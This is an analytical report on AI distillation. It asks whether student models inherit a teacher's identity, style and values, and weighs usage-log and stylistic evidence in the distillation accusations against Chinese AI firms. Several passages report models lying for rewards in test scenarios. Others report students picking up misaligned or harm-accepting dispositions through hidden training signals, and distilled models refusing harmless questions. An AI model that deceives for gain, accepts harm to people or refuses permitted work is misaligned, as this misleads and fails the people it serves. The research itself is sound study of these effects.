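In July 2026 Berczi and Kim, the MATS researchers who had asked Kimi K3 for its name, tested how much of Claude's behaviour comes with Claude's name. A model trained on many of Claude's outputs might have learned Claude as a separate character that the right prompt can bring out, learned only the name, or blended Claude's habits into its ordinary manner. The researchers added one line to a model's instructions, such as "You are Claude", and changed nothing else.

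They tested GLM 5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai), Kimi K3, Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Each model answered six factual questions on topics that the Chinese government restricts, giving 48 answers per identity. Each was also given five scenarios in which it was offered a reward for lying. In one, a hiring manager asks whether the model has finished summarising a document that it never received, and adds that only candidates who say yes will be hired. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and a second model's judgements largely matched.

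| | No instructions | "You are Claude" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2, uncensored answers | 17% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B, uncensored answers | 0% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2, lies | 63–69% | 22% |
| Kimi K3, lies | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, lies | 74% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B, lies | 87% | 97% |

GLM seems to respond to where its maker is supposed to be, and Claude is one of several names that imply a Western maker. When Berczi and Kim told GLM that a Western company had made it, 62% to 81% of its answers were uncensored, compared with 27% when they placed its maker in Beijing. GLM's results are therefore weaker evidence of a hidden Claude than they first appear. The drop in lying was even less specific to Claude. Any assistant identity, including ChatGPT's and GLM's own, reduced the rate to between 20% and 40%, and an instruction that contained only the date reduced it to 43%.

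Llama and Gemma lied more often when told that they were Claude, although Claude itself almost never lied in these scenarios. So a model can accept the name without Claude's honesty. (Berczi and Kim suspect that the instruction made these two models treat the scenarios as role-play.)

GLM's writing also changed under Claude's name. It used phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 42% of its answers to the scenarios, up from 12%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used them in 88%, and GPT-5.2 never did. But GLM also wrote "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, compared with 1% for the real Claude, and used long dashes in 93%, compared with none for Claude. This is a caricature of Claude, which GLM could have picked up from what people write about Claude on the web.

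Kimi K3 barely changed in either respect. It used Claude's honesty phrases in 11% of its answers with or without the name, and it lied as rarely as Claude and GPT-5.2. On seven of eight personality measures, K3's answers were statistically indistinguishable from Claude's, and GLM's matched Claude's almost as well. Berczi and Kim take this as a sign that recent assistants share a common character. They suggest that if Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's text, that text became part of K3's default manner.

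They do not regard any of this as proof of distillation, since a model can also learn about Claude's character in pretraining. The experiment is also limited as evidence about inheritance because it varied the prompt but not the training, so it cannot show how K3 would behave if its developer had used different data.

*Personascope*, which describes the measuring tool that Berczi and Kim used, has a more extreme example of models adopting a name without the matching behaviour. It compares several ways of making a model adopt the identity of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The resulting models made almost the same claims about their identity, but their answers to a question about values ranged from ordinary refusals to advice on finding compromising material about someone.

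### Students that kept their own positions

DeepSeek's openly distilled models allow a more direct test, because their teacher is known to be DeepSeek-R1, which conspicuously refuses or evades many questions that are sensitive in China. *R1dacted* (2025) reports a test that gave 10,030 prompts that R1 censors to six Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had distilled from it. The students censored only a very small share of the prompts. In one of the refusals, the student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1.

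Rawat and colleagues' method ranked R1 first every time for these same six students. An investigator who used it would have identified the right teacher but would have been mostly wrong to infer that the students shared R1's censorship, probably because DeepSeek distilled them mainly on reasoning problems, which rarely involve the political questions R1 refuses.

Ziqian Zhong's *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* found a similar separation in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which often called itself Claude after training on Claude Sonnet 4's everyday answers. Zhong also asked the models 20 questions on sensitive Chinese topics, five times each. Every fine-tuned version of Qwen asserted the Chinese government's position significantly more often than Claude and GPT-4o, which almost never did. The version trained on Claude's answers called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in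 all five of its answers on that subject, while Claude called the island's status "complex and contested". Claude's positions would have been hard to pass on in this case, because the training data contained only 1,000 everyday answers and Alibaba had presumably trained Qwen on these topics with some care.

Distillation can also change a student's behaviour without making it more like the teacher's. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from reasoning teachers with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. The distilled models produced stereotypes in 10.5% of answers to harmless prompts and refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while the instruction-tuned models did so in 4.9% and 0.5% of cases respectively. The distilled models also leaked less private information. The paper suggests that the stereotypes may have come from the teachers, but the comparison cannot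 establish this, because any new training can disturb what a model learned earlier. Testing whether the change depends on the teacher would require a second teacher with different habits. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) points out more generally that a student can perform well while its predictions still differ substantially from its teacher's.

### Subliminal learning

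The best-known evidence that behaviour can pass from teacher to student comes from data that seem to have no connection with the behaviour. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The share of answers in which the student named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%, according to the version published in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. (The researchers did the work as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.)

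They then tested a more serious trait. The teacher was GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code, which is known to make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. Students trained on this teacher's numbers gave answers rated as misaligned about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls, even though the researchers had removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. When the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only the correct and harmless ones, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for controls.

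The effect depends on the student and teacher starting from the same model. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not reliably to Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the only different models to influence each other, and they reportedly share their initial weights. The signal therefore cannot be an ordinary association between certain numbers and owls, because any capable model could have learned that.

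Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the condition. Suppose student and teacher start with identical weights, and the teacher's training changes them by a small amount Δ. On an unrelated input the teacher's output then changes by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each weight affects that output. The student now takes one small training step to match the teacher's new output. If the training minimises squared error, the step is

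ηJᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number. To see whether this points in the same direction as the teacher's change, multiply the two:

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student never moves away from the teacher overall, because a square cannot be negative. The teacher's change reduced its loss on its training task. Unless the product is exactly zero, which is rare, the student's step also reduces that loss slightly, even though the student never saw the task.

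In a network with two weights, a teacher's training might raise the first by 1 and the second by 2. If an unrelated output depends on these weights with strengths 3 and −1, it rises by 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. A student that starts from the teacher's original weights and trains to match this output raises its first weight by 3η and lowers its second by η, where η is the learning rate. The second weight moves the wrong way, but the dot product of the student's and teacher's weight changes is still positive (3η × 1 − η × 2 = η). If the student had started from different weights, the gap between the two outputs would reflect every difference between the models, and a positive dot product would no longer be guaranteed.

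The theorem covers a single small step and gives no minimum size for the effect. In practice the effect varies, and preferences for some animals did not transfer between open models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason. A *steering vector* is a direction added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. Preferences that steering did not produce, such as those for raccoons and giraffes, did not transfer through training data either. Vectors taken from one model also helped much less in predicting another model's text.

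The inherited trait can also be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) points out that the original Qwen experiments trained the student with the default instruction "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". Changing or removing that line before asking about animals weakened or eliminated the effect. Nature Asia's summary of the published paper also notes that a favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a set of moral views.

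These results matter most for companies that distil their own models, because the teacher and student often share a base. Rival companies normally start from different weights, so if Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's replies, the theorem would give no reason to expect that K3 absorbed Claude's values from text unrelated to those values.

### From one model family to another

The restriction to one base model is weaker when the training text has more meaning than a list of numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (November 2025) reported passing a liking for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan from one model family to others. They told Gemma 3 12B to put a love of one of these into short answers to everyday prompts. They removed answers that mentioned the target, had GPT-5-mini check the rest three times,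 and deleted any it found even slightly suspicious. After training on the remaining answers, Qwen3 14B and OLMo 2 13B named the target more often when asked for their favourite leader, place or religion.

The surviving text looks ordinary but still carries meaning. Asked for a colour that describes joy, the teacher that loved Catholicism answered "Gold", and the one that loved the United Kingdom answered "Cornflower blue". The teacher that loved New York repeatedly recommended public transport. Some students acquired a preference close to the intended one, such as Eastern Orthodoxy instead of Catholicism, or Lenin instead of Stalin. This would be expected if the students had picked up a cluster of associations that different models share.

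One commenter on *Subliminal learning across models* would therefore call the effect "subtle generalization" and reserve "subliminal learning" for effects that do not transfer between different models. The number experiments depend on the teacher and student having matching weights, which rival companies' models normally don't have. The Gemma experiment relies on associations that any model can learn from human writing, so it is more relevant to distillation between companies. But its teacher was instructed to fill its answers with a sentiment, unlike an ordinary teacher. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives a similar account of the research, in which transfer is most consistent between models with a common origin but can cross families if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

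### Teachers that differ only in their values

Two studies from October 2026 address the original question more directly by training the same student models on teachers with different values. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used 22 short scenarios to train one version of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people for the sake of a goal and another to avoid it. Both versions and the original model then answered 16,364 science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every teacher had answered correctly and trained three small models on one teacher's answers at a time.

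They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model running a business must choose between meeting its target and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model avoided the harm.

| | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Student Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
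| Student Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The highest- and lowest-scoring teachers are about 31 points apart, and the gap between their students is 28 points for one student model and 23 for another. Granite is an IBM model, so the disposition passed between model families through correct answers to science questions. The third student model, Ministral-8B, showed the same ordering.

The effect was much weaker with teachers made from Mistral Small 3.2, even though those teachers were 27 points apart. Granite's students hardly differed. Tang and Yen do not know why. A difference in values between two possible teachers therefore does not guarantee that their students will differ.

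The students also showed no consistent difference in how often they complied with harmful requests. But the teachers hardly differed either, so there was little for the students to inherit, and the result is only weak evidence that refusals are not inherited.

To find which parts of the answers passed on the disposition, Tang and Yen looked for positions where the two Qwen teachers would have chosen different next words. These made up about 2% of positions and often involved ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of the training cut the gap between the Granite students from 23 points to 10, and between the Qwen students from 28 to 20, so they account for only part of the gap. Leaving out the same number of random positions made little difference. When another model paraphrased the answers, the gap remained in all nine combinations of rewriter and student.

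This is a problem for inferring values from a stylistic fingerprint. The two teachers were versions of one model, and their word choices did not distinguish them in 98% of positions. A style classifier that correctly identified Qwen3-32B as the teacher would not indicate whether the student would accept harm to people in 69% of scenarios or 41%.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured political and social opinions instead. They chose questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans where the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. They trained pairs of Llama 3.1 8B teachers on these answers so that the two teachers leaned opposite ways. Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from one of three sets (common-sense puzzles, academic knowledge or school mathematics), and three smaller models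 were trained on the answers. None of these questions asked for an opinion about the groups.

To score a model, they count the questions on which its answer matches each group's majority, n₁ and n₂, and compute

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Suppose one student matches the Democratic majority on 45 questions and the Republican one on 30, which gives 0.60. Another student, from the opposite teacher, matches them on 36 and 39, which gives 0.48. The preference gap is 0.12. (The numbers are invented.)

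The gap was positive for every student, question set, type of teacher training and pair of groups, including on opinion questions that the teachers' training had not covered. It was smallest for the student Qwen3-1.7B. For two of the question sets, the teacher's answers were option labels, so part of the gap could come from a preference for certain positions in a list. But the gap also appeared with mathematics problems, where the teacher wrote free text.

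Liu and colleagues compared students of two opposed teachers but included no neutral teacher, so a gap between the students may mean that one moved or that both did. Their survey was also purely American. They showed that opinions can pass through unrelated tasks, but did not test whether a Chinese student model with an American teacher takes on American cultural assumptions. Researchers have given language models surveys from many countries, though apparently not to compare students of different teachers.

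In both studies, the teachers' differences were artificial and large. Commercial assistants may differ much less, as the scenarios about lying suggest for Claude, GPT-5.2 and K3. Smaller differences would be harder to find in a student.

A developer's later training also affects how much of an inherited leaning remains. Tang and Yen trained students further with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers. All the students then avoided harm more often, but those of the harm-accepting teacher still did so less than those of the original teacher, by 13 points for Qwen and 7 for Granite. Liu and colleagues tried to remove opinions from a Llama model by training it on a balanced mixture. Ordinary fine-tuning returned it to about equal agreement with both parties, while DPO changed it little. An inherited leaning may therefore persist in one company's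 model but not in another's, depending on how each company trained it afterwards.

### Values passed on by a judge

A model that rates another's answers during training may also pass on its values. Berdoz, Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a biased judge can pass on its bias this way. A neutral copy of Qwen2.5-7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy served as the judge and scored each sequence c by

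log p(c | judge told to love the animal) − log p(c | neutral judge)

The highest-scoring sequence became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. Each comparison gives the student a single bit of information: which of two of its own sequences the judge ranked higher.

A student trained on these preferences favoured the judge's animal more than a control did, and one trained on the reversed preferences favoured it less. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas, and a second round of judging and training strengthened it in some cases.

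The demonstration used only three animals and one base model. Its scoring rule selects the sequences that best express the bias, whereas a commercial judge is usually asked which answer is better. Berdoz and colleagues ran only preliminary tests with judges that give a verdict in words.

One of Tang and Yen's experiments produced a result that does not depend on teacher and student sharing a base model. The students wrote all the answers themselves, and the teachers only supplied token-by-token probabilities for them. Granite students scored by the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 33.4% of scenarios, compared with 42.5% for those scored by the harm-avoiding teacher. These probabilities carry far more information than a rating, so the method still differs from ordinary AI feedback. But the result makes it more plausible that Olmo 3 took on some preferences of the Qwen model that judged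 its answers.

### One persona or separate habits

Researchers disagree about how closely a model's style and values are connected. According to the *persona selection model* (Marks et al., 2026), pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is evidence about who this character is. If the examples sound like Claude, the model may infer the rest of Claude's character, including its name and opinions, even if no example mentions them.

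Some experiments fit this view because training a model on a narrow habit brought out a whole character. Models trained on insecure code gave answers that were hostile to humans, as if the code revealed a malicious author. Models trained to use outdated bird names answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38.

However, the persona selection model is easy to fit to results after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so its supporters could also have explained the result if the models had stayed friendly. The bird names are harder to explain away, since hardly anyone who uses them today believes it is 1880.

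Even if style does evoke a persona, the persona's values may differ from the teacher's, because the student would be drawing on what its pretraining data associates with that style. GLM's overuse of "I appreciate" shows how much a model's representation of Claude can differ from Claude itself. A student might likewise adopt the opinions that people on the web attribute to Claude, or those of an older version of Claude.

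On the other view, style and values are separate habits that developers train with different data. Thousands of ordinary conversations shape a model's tone, while specific examples and rewards determine what it refuses and how it talks about Taiwan. Distilling a model's everyday answers would then copy its tone but not its positions. The R1 students and Zhong's Qwen fit this view, as does the August finding that students could write more like a model without claiming to be that model more often.

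A supporter of the persona view can reply that Alibaba's post-training had fixed Qwen's positions on China too firmly for 1,000 answers to shift them. This is plausible, and suggests that the two views may apply to different cases. Training on a style should more easily bring out the values and behaviour associated with it in base models, and on topics where a developer has done little training. Repeating Zhong's test on base models could check this. If a base model tuned on Claude's everyday answers also moved towards Claude's positions on China, while one tuned on human answers did not, that would be good evidence for the persona view.

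Neither view easily explains Tang and Yen's results. Their teachers passed on a disposition through science answers with hardly any visible difference in style, so the students had no obvious persona to recognise. The answers also contained no examples of the choices that changed.

### An experiment that could separate style from values

Researchers would have to vary values and style independently to show that a student model inherits values and whether style carries them. They would train four copies of the same student on answers to the same questions, using a different combination of two styles and two sets of values for each copy.

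| | Written in style A | Written in style B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with values X | Student 1 | Student 2 |
| Teacher with values Y | Student 3 | Student 4 |

If students inherit a teacher's values regardless of its style, students 1 and 2 should make similar choices, and so should students 3 and 4. If style evokes values, students 1 and 3 should make similar choices instead. Tang and Yen in effect compared students 1 and 3, since the teachers in their study had different values but nearly the same style. Their paraphrasing test also changed the wording, but did not shift it towards the style of a model with known, different values.

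A test of values must not measure style instead. A judge that reads free-form answers may rate a student model as more honest because the student writes "I want to be direct with you". Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem if researchers shuffle the options. Researchers should also repeat the test under different instructions, since a one-line change could remove the owl preference. They should include a copy trained on human answers to show the effect of fine-tuning alone.

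To test this on real products, researchers could use the same everyday prompts to distil Claude, GPT and a Chinese assistant into separate copies of one open model. They could then give the teacher and student models a cross-national survey that includes questions on which the teachers disagree. Even a clear result would show only that such values can be inherited. To find out whether K3 inherited any from Claude, an investigator would also need a version of K3 from before the suspected training, which only Moonshot could provide.

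## Fingerprints as evidence in distillation disputes

Companies and governments have accused developers of distillation without running experiments of this kind. Since January 2025, they have relied on usage logs, resemblances between models, models' statements about their own identity, and official claims about unpublished information. Several of the accusers compete with the companies they accuse.

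### OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Copyleaks result

When DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had copied one of OpenAI's models to build it, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI later told a House committee in a memo that DeepSeek had trained its AI by distilling US models, according to a Reuters report of 12 February 2026 that Desai and colleagues cite.

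In 2025, Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that its stylistic classifier attributed most of the texts it tested from DeepSeek's R1 to OpenAI. The company had a commercial interest in this result, which advertised its ability to tell models apart. Alshammari and Rao (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether Copyleaks' detector could tell machine text from human text, which is a different task from identifying the model. The detector recognised DeepSeek's text almost perfectly, even after paraphrasing, but its accuracy fell to 71% on text altered to sound more human.

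Copyleaks' own data give reason to doubt that the label "OpenAI" identifies a model's teacher. The classifier could leave a text unattributed, and it did so for nearly all texts by Microsoft's Phi-4. Copyleaks took this as a sign of independent training, but Microsoft had trained Phi-4 partly on text by GPT models. The classifier therefore missed a known student of OpenAI's models. This doesn't show that it was wrong about R1, but it does show that the label may not reflect a model's training history.

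The label also depends on which models the classifier can choose from. When DeepSeek was not an option, Sun and colleagues' classifier mostly labelled DeepSeek's answers Phi-4, not ChatGPT. Other research supports Copyleaks' finding that DeepSeek's writing was close to OpenAI's. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that answers by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were harder to classify than those of other models, and that V3 called itself ChatGPT. But neither this similarity nor o1's high rank in Rawat and colleagues' test of R1 shows whether DeepSeek queried OpenAI's models or picked up their text from public datasets or the web.

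### Anthropic's usage logs

Anthropic's accusations rest mainly on its records of who used Claude and how. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says it connected accounts to companies through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their platforms. It also says it used the metadata to trace accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

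If this description is accurate, it is good evidence that people at these companies queried Claude on a large scale. Shared datasets and web text can explain why two models write alike, but not the accounts. That the companies trained on Claude's responses is still an inference. It is fairly strong for MiniMax, because Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A company that was only comparing its model with Claude would also switch to the newest version, but it would hardly need 13 million exchanges.

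However, the number of exchanges is not the number of training examples. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Those grades could shape a student model without exposing it to any of Claude's text, so a search for Claude's style might find nothing. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. Training on those replies would make a student behave less like Claude, even though Claude wrote them.

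Anthropic made a larger accusation in a June letter to US senators, reported by Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* and by Lawfare. Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. According to Lawfare, Anthropic also warned in the letter that such campaigns turn American investment into a subsidy for geopolitical competitors. In February it had argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it supports. Anthropic therefore had political as well as commercial reasons to publicise its findings, and outsiders could see only its summary of the logs.

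### Kimi K3 and the White House

When Kimi K3 was released on 16 July, attention moved from accounts to the model's claims to be Claude. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that he also described an internal Moonshot platform for switching quickly between methods of access. Analysing K3's text couldn't reveal such a platform, so Kratsios must have had another source, perhaps a provider's logs or intelligence. Without knowing the source, outsiders can't judge how reliable it is.

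The part about Fable looks doubtful. Hamit reports that some experts questioned whether Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two launches were so close together. In September Anthropic published its own account of Moonshot's activity, which mentions Opus but not Fable. Anthropic describes only Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) as having targeted Fable, and says Zhipu gave up.

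A day before Kratsios's statement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that US authorities were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. Deliberately planted watermarks would be much better evidence than a similar style, but Bessent named no model, test or error rate in the remarks that AFP quoted. He may have been using "watermarks" loosely to mean telltale phrases or identity claims.

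### Comparing reasoning in August

In August, researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS and the security company Snyk compared the output of open models with reasoning that Anthropic and OpenAI normally hide. According to The Indian Express, they used 90 questions and gave the open models the first few words of a closed model's reasoning. For certain prompts, K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Thinking Machines' Inkling showed no such similarity to Opus. Their paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), reports that Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 also adopted the closed models' style more readily than other models did.

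Any capable model tends to continue in the style of the words it is given. If that were the whole explanation, DeepSeek and Inkling should have done the same. They are imperfect controls, though, because their developers may have trained them to reason in a different style that a few words could not change.

In one published example, the borrowed opening was only five tokens long. K3 then reasoned for 335 tokens, compared with 567 when it started on its own and 449 for Opus. The opening made K3's reasoning much shorter, but its length was still about as far from Opus's as before.

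The researchers also tested whether the open models had memorised the hidden reasoning. When given only the problem, none showed evidence that it could reproduce the reasoning word for word in practice. K3 did better with text that customers can see. On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, after reasoning in its own words, it could reproduce 16 consecutive tokens of GPT-5.6 Sol's answer in as few as about 100 queries. Solutions to competition problems use a lot of standard wording, so K3 could have produced the same 16 tokens independently, but the other models could have done so too, and they showed no comparable effect.

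K3 resembled models from two rival companies. Distillation could explain the resemblance, but so could shared data or reward training. The researchers say their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Because K3 at full precision needs eight high-end GPUs, they relied partly on outside services to run the models, and they could not rule out that differences between services affected the results.

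The DeepSeek result does not clear DeepSeek of Anthropic's September accusation that it collected Opus's reasoning. The exchanges Anthropic counted took place in July, and a model available for testing in August had probably finished most of its training before then.

### Requests forwarded to Claude

In July, people also cited matching outputs when they claimed that DeepSeek's service was passing some requests to Claude. Matching outputs are better evidence for this claim than for distillation, because a service that forwards requests returns the other model's own words.

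In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported, with evidence from Anthropic's logs, that DeepSeek tagged users who reached its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus. This supports the July claim that requests were forwarded, but not the claim that they went to Fable. A mistake about the model would not be surprising, since Desai and colleagues' detectors recognised a company far more reliably than a particular version.

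Anthropic says Moonshot did the same with its Kimi customers, relaying almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If it did, some people who thought they were testing Kimi were testing Claude. Besides distillation and web text, forwarding could also explain the four "Claude" answers that the MATS researchers received on 17 July. An investigator can rule it out by running K3's published weights on independent hardware. Forwarding does not easily explain the dated Claude identifiers that Greenblatt obtained, because the real Claude models did not produce them.

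Anthropic's September report covers seven companies and gives these totals for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges attributed | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

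The totals cover periods that differ too much to rank the companies, and the exchanges served different purposes. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Shared infrastructure also complicates attribution. Anthropic found that some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking an account to one company doesn't establish that all its requests came from that company.

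Anthropic also went further than in February by naming models. It says that Alibaba used the transcripts to distil Claude's capabilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it published no training records. The 151 million exchanges counted for Alibaba took place from May to July, so they cannot have helped train the Qwen3.5 Plus model that the survey of misnamed models tested in March. Anthropic may mean earlier exchanges or later models in the 3.5 series.

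In SenseTime's case, the logs may contain more direct evidence of training. Anthropic says that the company bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, then used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. A provider whose model writes the training code may see which data the code loads. Such records would do much more than query logs alone to show that a company trained on a model's outputs, but outsiders would need access to them to verify the claim.

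### The American agencies' warning

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published the same week as Anthropic's report, makes similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It states that DeepSeek used its campaigns to train both R1 and V3, which supports what OpenAI had alleged since 2025. The agencies may have evidence from outside the companies, but if they relied on OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs, their agreement with those companies is not independent confirmation.

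The agencies advise providers to look for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and coordinated behaviour across groups of accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An ordinary business that automates its work may also do some of these things. No provider in these disputes has published a false-alarm rate for its detection, so outsiders cannot make the same calculation for logs that Rawat and colleagues' results allow for their test.

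*Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026) reports that Shao, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, had an open model generate training examples and used Claude only to send out the tasks and analyse the results. He says that Anthropic's system treated this as training a competitor, ended his sessions and moved him to an older model. Anthropic had not commented, so it is unclear whether this was a false alarm. But his account suggests that usage patterns alone might not show whether a model was trained on Claude's outputs, because Claude can manage a training project without supplying any of the data.

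The agencies also suggest that providers give suspected distillers stylistically inconsistent replies, or switch them to weaker models without telling them. This could protect the provider's capabilities but make later attribution harder. A student trained on deliberately varied replies would have less of the teacher's usual style to inherit, and an investigator who collected ordinary replies from the teacher would be comparing the student with the wrong text. Providers could avoid this by keeping the altered replies for comparison, or by planting a mark in them.

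### What each kind of evidence can establish

The disputes often treat these kinds of evidence as interchangeable, although they bear on different steps between a query and a finished model.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Certain accounts queried the teacher | Who controlled them, and what happened to the replies | Usually only the provider |
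| Style | The suspect writes like a candidate | Distillation, shared data, web text or a missing candidate | Anyone who can query both |
| Identity claims | The suspect, or a model behind its service, gives a certain name | Where the name came from | Anyone, until the developer changes the model or service |
| Probability tests | A candidate's text became more probable after an earlier version | Direct queries, public data, a related teacher or other training | Anyone with suitable weights |
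| Developers' own documents | Named outputs went into the training data | Anything the developers left out | Anyone who can read them |

Developers' documents are the most direct evidence of training. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and using 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers show what went into particular research models, but not what Alibaba used for its main products.

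Combining several kinds of evidence helps only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose two tests are each 2.6 times as likely to be positive when the accusation is true as when it is false, the figure calculated earlier from Rawat and colleagues' results. If the tests are independent, two positive results would raise a 30% suspicion to about 74%. If a single public dataset would make both tests positive, the first result would raise the suspicion to about 53% and the second would add nothing. K3's identity claims, Claude-like phrasing and reasoning style could share a cause in this way. Logs are a separate kind of evidence because they record accounts and requests, which a resemblance between the models' texts can't produce.

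Anthropic's logs can be roughly compared with stylistic evidence for three companies. Anthropic's February counts were highest for MiniMax, then Moonshot, then DeepSeek. In Ko and colleagues' results for later models, MiniMax's texts were also attributed to Claude most often, followed by those from Moonshot's Kimi and then DeepSeek's. Most of DeepSeek's texts were attributed to GPT, which fits OpenAI's accusation. However, two unrelated rankings of three companies would match one time in six by chance, and the models that Ko and colleagues tested may have learned from exchanges that Anthropic did not count. The match modestly supports the accusations as a group but is weak evidence about any one model.

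### Replies, defences and the law

The accused companies have said little in public. According to Hamit, Moonshot had not responded to the White House by 23 July, and Alibaba did not reply to questions about the June letter from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. China's government has answered more often. ПРАЙМ's *Anthropic уличила китайских конкурентов в скрытом использовании Claude* (2026) reports that, after the American agencies' accusations in September, a spokesman for China's embassy in Washington called the charges unfounded and politically motivated. This general denial doesn't address the account records, but the accusers have not published those records in a form that anyone could rebut in detail.

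Chinese critics have focused on Anthropic's motive and on how common distillation is. In Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Tian Feng accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and notes that the whole industry uses distillation. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. He is right that distillation is common practice, and Anthropic concedes this, but the June letter was about fraudulent accounts and covert collection, which other companies' legitimate distillation does not excuse.

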